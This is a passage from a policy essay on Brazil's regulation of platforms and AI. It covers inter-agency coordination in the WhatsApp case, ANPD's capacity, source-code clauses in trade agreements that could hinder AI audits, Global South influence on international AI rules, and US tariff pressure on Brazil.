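In *Inter-agency coordination and digital platform regulation* (2024), Kira studied an attempt by Brazilian agencies to apply several laws to one platform. In January 2021 WhatsApp, which had about 146 million users in Brazil, told users they could lose the app if they did not accept new terms of service describing how it shared data with Facebook. After a consumer group complained, four federal bodies took up the case together: the consumer protection secretariat, the federal prosecutors, CADE and ANPD, which was then only a few months old.

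In May 2021 they asked WhatsApp to delay the new terms and to keep serving people who refused them. ANPD led the technical work. A year later it concluded that the companies had carried out its recommendations, but opened a separate inquiry into data sharing with Facebook.

Kira interviewed nine people who worked or had worked for the four bodies. The bodies already had formal cooperation agreements, but their joint effort depended heavily on officials who knew one another. One interviewee said it happened "because of the people who were in the four places". Such cooperation may not last once new officials are appointed.

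ANPD began with 30 staff and answered to the president's office, which limited its resources and independence. One interviewee thought such a small team could carry out only a tenth of its ideal agenda. The shortage gave ANPD a reason to seek allies, but it may also have slowed the investigation. The prosecutors eventually disagreed with ANPD about whether WhatsApp could rely on "legitimate interest", a legal ground for using personal data without consent, and decided to investigate on their own.

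Kira suggests that limited capacity may explain some of these disagreements. Her interviews can't show whether it does, because they took place in March 2022, two months before the four bodies published their final positions. The prosecutors also had a broader mandate than ANPD, so they might have disagreed with it even if it had had more staff.

Another interviewee said that Brazil had imported, or at least taken inspiration from, an advanced EU data protection law without first having a culture of data protection. The slow development of Brazil's enforcement agency supports this. Brazil adopted the law in 2018, created the authority to enforce it in 2020 and made that authority independent of the presidency only in 2022.

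Few of Kira's interviewees wanted a single digital regulator. She notes that this is unsurprising, since their own agencies would have lost power to it. But they also argued, reasonably, that with several agencies, if a company gains too much influence over one, another can still act. They preferred lighter measures, such as duties to consult and clear procedures for sharing information. A policy brief from Oxford's Lemann Foundation Programme (2023) proposed that each agency train some staff to lead on cooperation. It also suggested that Brazil's Internet Steering Committee coordinate the agencies, much as the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings British regulators together. Brazil would again be borrowing from abroad, but this model would be easy to copy because the British forum has no enforcement powers.

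### A British duty of care in Brazil

Kira is now researching a foreign rule that would demand more of Brazil, a duty of care that platforms owe their users. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 imposes this duty, and Brazil's stalled platform bill, Bill 2630/2020, adopted the same idea. The British Academy's *Platform regulation in Brazil and in the UK* describes an ongoing project by Kira, Phoebe Li of Sussex and Ivar Hartmann of Insper, a Brazilian university, on how to turn the duty into workable rules and whether it is adequate when algorithms decide what people see. The project's first policy brief, *Duty of care and regulation of digital platforms* (Brito Cruz, Kira and Hartmann, 2025), examines the duty from a Brazilian perspective.

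The British duty of care relies on Ofcom, an established communications regulator that writes detailed codes and can fine companies. Kira's WhatsApp study mentions five Brazilian bodies, including Anatel, CADE and ANPD, as candidates for a similar role. If Brazil adopted the duty without choosing a regulator, companies would have to guess what it required until the courts ruled on it.

Brazil's Supreme Court changed the rules on platform liability before Congress had resolved the issue. Platforms had generally been liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order to remove them. In June 2025 the court ruled that they could also be liable if they failed to act on a notice about criminal or unlawful content. For the most serious material, such as child sexual abuse, it imposed a duty of care and made platforms liable for systemic failures. The Social Science Research Council says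 it is unclear how platforms and judges will apply the ruling. It also expects platforms to rely more on automated moderation without being adequately required to explain how it works.

Brazilian courts can act forcefully. Hartmann and Kira (2025), in *Between Courts and Congress*, recount how Justice Alexandre de Moraes suspended X throughout the country in August 2024 after it defied orders to remove content and suspend accounts. The block lasted several weeks. But courts are better suited to punishing open defiance than to checking, year after year, whether a company has assessed its risks properly.

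### What ANPD would have to do about AI

Kira hasn't applied these findings to AI. If they carry over, Brazil could pass an AI law that suits its needs and still be unable to enforce it.

Bill 2338/2023 would have ANPD coordinate AI oversight and directly supervise AI in sectors without their own regulator. The Senate left some details to be settled later, such as the deadline for explaining a decision. Bill 6237/2025, the government's companion bill, would set up the wider system of regulators.

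CADE's task under the competition bill looks manageable compared with overseeing AI. The Ministry of Finance expects CADE to designate between five and ten companies, so it could study each one closely. AI oversight could involve thousands of employers, hospitals, schools and police forces, too many for ANPD to write separate obligations for each. ANPD would need general rules and a way to choose which complaints to pursue. It might also have to find the high-risk systems first, since the Senate removed the requirement that suppliers assess most systems before release.

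Coordination would also be difficult. Suppose a bank uses software that wrongly rejects job applicants. The central bank supervises the bank, ANPD protects the applicants' data, and labour prosecutors deal with discrimination at work. Each could reasonably leave the case to the others, or they could reach different conclusions, as ANPD and the federal prosecutors did about WhatsApp. Making ANPD the coordinator would help only if the other bodies had to consult it and it had enough staff to respond.

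ANPD is no longer the 30-person office that Kira's interviewees described. In September 2025 the government issued a measure to turn it into a full regulatory agency with 200 new specialist posts. On the same day, President Lula signed a law on children's online safety that ANPD also has to enforce, so the new posts can't all go to AI. Experts in data protection law also won't necessarily know how to test a recruitment or facial recognition system.

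CADE is already treating AI as a competition problem. MLex's *WhatsApp’s reach shapes Brazil-specific antitrust test for AI competition* reports that CADE is examining whether WhatsApp's near-universal use in Brazil gives Meta a unique gatekeeping role in distributing AI services. AI disputes may therefore reach CADE, the more experienced regulator, before Congress finishes deciding what powers to give ANPD.

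## Can Global South states shape international rules on AI?

A country can also help write the international rules that others later follow. Kira has studied how this happens in digital trade, the branch of trade policy that covers data flows, electronic payments and, increasingly, AI. In *Norm Entrepreneurship in Digital Trade*, Jones, Kira and Tavengerwei (2024) identified Singapore as a norm entrepreneur, meaning a state that promotes a new international rule and persuades others to adopt it. But Singapore is rich, so we can't assume poorer states could do the same.

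### Singapore and the new digital trade rules

Jones, Kira and Tavengerwei compared 12 trade agreements signed between March 2018 and January 2023. The United States had shaped the first three, and the researchers wanted to know what changed after it stepped back. They sorted the digital provisions into 34 issues and scored each agreement on each issue:

- 0 if it had no provision;
- 1 if the wording was purely aspirational, such as a promise to "endeavour to" do something;
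- 2 if the provision was binding but vague, such as a duty to cooperate;
- 3 if it was binding and specific enough that a state could clearly break it;
- 4 if it was also very detailed and wider in scope.

They added up to three stars where a provision left governments room for exceptions. For example, a ban on restricting data flows might score 3 for strictness but get three stars if each government could decide when to ignore it.

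The later agreements covered 14 issues that the three US-led ones had not, including digital identities, electronic invoices and AI. All 14 first appeared in agreements to which Singapore was a party. Twelve first appeared in 2020, either in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) between Singapore, Chile and New Zealand or in a deal between Singapore and Australia. The UK's later agreements with Australia and New Zealand also covered many of them, although Singapore was not a party to either.

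This doesn't prove that Singapore thought of these clauses, since its partners could have proposed some of them. Jones and colleagues therefore also cite Singapore's stated aim of helping to develop global digital trade rules, its training programmes for other countries, and the design of DEPA, whose separate modules are easy to copy. They also interviewed Singaporean negotiators, who have an obvious reason to credit their own country. The evidence that Singapore wanted to shape global rules is stronger than the evidence about who wrote which clause.

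All six agreements in what the researchers call the Singapore-led wave had a clause on governing AI, while none of the three US-led agreements did. These clauses are weak. Three score 1 and three score 2, and they mostly commit governments to cooperate on matters such as ethical principles or algorithmic transparency. The scoring involves some judgment, as the article gives the Singapore–UK clause only a 1 despite describing it as containing "substantive obligations". Jones and colleagues defend the soft wording, arguing that strict commitments would be premature because governments don't yet know what good AI regulation looks like.

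The same agreements are much stricter about source code, a subject closely related to AI. Nine of the 12 limit governments' power to demand it from companies, and those provisions all score 3 or 4. Singapore's agreements largely took these provisions from the American agreements. Singapore added new subjects to digital trade law but did much less to change the strict rules that already existed.

Developing countries played a smaller part in this. Chile helped to found DEPA, but the researchers found no evidence that it then promoted the approach to others. By the end of 2023 Costa Rica and Peru had applied to join, as had China and Canada, but other countries had already designed the agreement. In their own regional agreement, China and many Southeast Asian countries reused much of the existing wording but exempted the e-commerce chapter from dispute settlement, so no member can enforce it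 against another. This protected their freedom to regulate but did not create a new rule for other countries to follow.

Brazil, India and the countries of Africa belong to none of the 12 agreements. The researchers chose agreements with extensive digital provisions, so their results can't show what these countries have achieved elsewhere.

### How a trade agreement can block an audit

Source code consists of the instructions that programmers write for a computer. In a typical source code clause, a government promises not to demand access to the code of software owned by a company from a partner country as a condition of importing, selling or using that software. These clauses are meant to stop governments from forcing foreign companies to hand over their technology. Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* that the clauses now hinder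 AI regulation. Kira did not work on this policy brief, but she and her co-authors had briefly criticised the same clauses in the trade study.

A regulator might want to audit a foreign company's off-the-shelf recruitment software before employers start using it. The regulator could first submit pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's age. This "black-box" test uses only the system's inputs and outputs. If older applicants get lower scores, the regulator will want to know why. To find out, it may need the code, the training data and the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

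Treaties usually don't define "source code", so it's unclear how much of this the clause covers. A broad reading could include the interface that outside software uses to send requests to the system. In that case the regulator might not even be able to require the first test.

The regulator's options then depend on the agreement's exceptions. Under the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which includes Mexico, Peru and Chile, a government may order a company to modify its code to comply with the law, but the exception doesn't mention access to the code. The regulator could order the company to remove the age bias but not check how it had done so. General exceptions for public morals, public order and health might help in extreme cases. Agreements also usually exempt government procurement, so a ministry could demand the code of software it was buying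 for itself, but the exemption might not cover a private contractor that recruits on the ministry's behalf.

The newer agreement between the UK and Ukraine would let the audit go ahead. A regulator can require a company to make its code available for an inspection or investigation, as long as the government prevents leaks. A "designated conformity assessment body" may also see the code, but the agreement doesn't define the term, so a private auditing firm might not qualify. A law that let trade unions inspect recruitment software before an employer installed it would probably fall outside the exception.

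Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping their code secret, but Jones and colleagues argue that trade secrets law already protects them, and that the governments accused of forcing disclosure haven't signed treaties with source code clauses. They also report that the EU narrowed parts of its AI Act to stay consistent with its trade commitments. The United States withdrew its support for source code clauses in October 2023. New Zealand stopped negotiating them after the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, found that the CPTPP clause didn't adequately address concerns about biased algorithms.

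At a World Trade Organization (WTO) forum in September 2023, Mariana Rielli of Data Privacy Brasil warned that such a clause could prevent Brazil from fully applying its AI bill. Brazil had not joined any large regional agreement with a source code clause, but Rielli said it faced growing pressure to join one. She conceded, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *The intersection between AI regulation in the South and digital trade clauses*, that transparency doesn't always require source code. The impact assessments in Bill 2338/2023, for instance, are largely documents that companies write themselves, and the UK–Ukraine clause doesn't protect prose descriptions of algorithms. A similar clause would therefore threaten a Brazilian regulator's ability to verify an assessment more than its power to demand one.

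Two other speakers explained why checks before release matter. Sofía Scasserra of the Transnational Institute described an algorithm in Colombia that gave jobs only to food delivery workers who kept moving around the city, which endangered them and added to pollution. The workers eventually won changes by protesting, but the state might have found the problem earlier by examining the algorithm. Deborah James of the Center for Economic and Policy Research doubted that exceptions would be enough, because trade tribunals have tended to put commercial interests first.

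### BRICS, New Delhi and the United Nations

Global South governments have also sought influence over AI through declarations and the UN. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on the global governance of AI in Rio de Janeiro. They wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, defended each country's right to make its own rules, and called for helping developing countries build their own capacity. Brazil chaired the group that year, which gave it unusual influence over the agenda. But the statement is not binding, and because China is a leading AI power, we can't tell how much of the statement reflects the influence of poorer members.

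In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first summit in the global AI series to be held in the Global South. Hosting let India set the agenda, but the commitments governments made there were voluntary. Data Privacy Brasil had hoped the summit would put developing countries' priorities first and improve coordination among them, but concluded that many such expectations had not been met. It also noted a contrast between Brazilian President Lula's speech and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi's position. Brazil and India may want different things from international rules, which would make a common Global South position harder to reach.

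The UN offers developing countries a more permanent way to take part. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the dialogue's first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. Developing countries have places on the panel, can join the dialogue like every other member state, and hold most of the votes in the General Assembly. However, the panel can only assess evidence, and the dialogue can't require a government or company to do anything.

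Global South states therefore have the most influence in forums that can't bind anyone, while the strict rules are in trade agreements that most of them didn't write. The WTO is a partial exception because it decides by consensus, so a single member can block a decision to keep its own options open, although it can't create a rule on AI that way. According to the Washington Examiner's *Brazil’s digital power grab punishes America and helps China*, a hostile commentary, Brazil was the only country to block a longer renewal of the WTO's ban on tariffs on electronic transmissions.

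### American pressure on Brazil's digital rules

In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods. He cited Brazil's prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and its court orders against American social media companies. The US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs in February 2026 because the administration had no authority to impose them under emergency powers, as Xinhua's *U.S. unveils 25 pct tariffs on certain goods from Brazil* (2026) reports.

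The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) had meanwhile opened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, a law against unfair foreign trade practices. In July 2026 it imposed a 25% tariff on some Brazilian goods, with exemptions for coffee, beef and certain orange products. Digital trade and electronic payments together were one of the six grounds USTR (2026) gave for the tariff. The others included ethanol, illegal deforestation and anti-corruption enforcement, so we can't treat the whole tariff as a penalty for digital regulation.

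The digital findings were also fairly narrow. According to the Government of Brazil's *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026), they concerned only Pix, the central bank's instant payment system, and confidential court orders to remove posts or suspend accounts. USTR had declined for the time being to make findings on the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on platform liability or on limits to sending personal data abroad. By this account, the AI bill played no part. Brazil also argued that its courts apply the same rules to domestic and foreign companies, and that American firms such as Google use Pix successfully.

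USTR also criticised Bill 4675/2025, the platform competition bill, in its March 2026 annual report on trade barriers, according to The Rio Times' *White House Targets Brazil Over Pix, Blusinhas Tax and Social Media* (2026). In July, 20 members of the House of Representatives asked USTR to raise the bill in any trade talks with Brazil. In their letter, released by the Office of Rep. Adrian Smith (2026), they accuse Brazil of planning to "intentionally replicate" the EU's Digital Markets Act. Resemblance to European law has become a trade grievance, which gives Brazilian officials a reason to emphasise the differences. The Washington Examiner commentary, which isn't a statement of US policy, also objects to the AI bill.

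In November 2026 the United States proposed another 10% tariff, this time on aircraft and sugar. *Governo avalia que novo tarifaço dos EUA busca proteger big techs* (León, 2026) reports that Brazil's government thinks the proposal is meant partly to discourage it from regulating large technology companies and partly to secure a deal on critical minerals. *Brazil Sees Big Tech Motive in US Jet Tariff* (Santos, 2026) reports that the public can comment until 30 December. Brazil is not a neutral judge of American motives, but the congressional letter shows that some American politicians want to use trade talks against its competition bill.

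### Does Washington constrain Brazil more than Brussels does?

The drafters of Brazil's bills borrowed from EU law voluntarily, whereas American pressure through tariffs hurts exporters who have nothing to do with digital policy. An aircraft manufacturer that loses American sales has a reason to lobby against a platform law that would never apply to it. In Bradford's theory, by contrast, exporters lobby for stricter rules at home.

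The pressure may have worked better elsewhere. In *Trump’s Updated “Special Book”*, St. Louis (2026) says tariff threats pushed other countries into "reciprocal trade agreements" aimed at many of the policies USTR complains about. St. Louis works for Public Citizen, which campaigns against such agreements, but the claim is plausible, since a small country that depends on the American market would find it harder than Brazil to refuse.

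There is less evidence that Brazil has yielded to American pressure. Its AI bill was delayed and its competition bill narrowed in June and July 2026, as USTR announced its findings and then its tariff. The timing suggests a connection, but Brazilian reports give domestic reasons for both changes. American pressure could still have strengthened business opposition without appearing in the reports.

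Brazil has also kept legislating despite U.S. threats. The government sent the competition bill to Congress two months after USTR opened its investigation. When the Chamber of Deputies fast-tracked the bill in March 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that it singled out mainly American companies (*U.S. Chamber Warns Brazil’s Proposed Digital Platform Legislation Would Harm Consumers*, 2026). Deputies passed it on 3 December, about a week after news of the proposed aircraft tariff. Lula has refused to change Pix, and The Rio Times predicted that tariffs aimed at it could make him more popular.

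Washington now probably does more than Brussels to discourage Brazil from regulating technology. Brussels still has more influence on what Brazil's laws contain, as the AI bill's high-risk list shows. The balance could change if Brazil and the US settle their tariff dispute. *A nova etapa na disputa das tarifas entre Brasil e EUA* (Machado da Costa, 2026) reported that Washington was due to present its negotiating terms in November. If Brazil accepted a source code clause in return for lower tariffs, the clause would limit Brazilian AI regulators in a way that borrowing from the EU AI Act never has.
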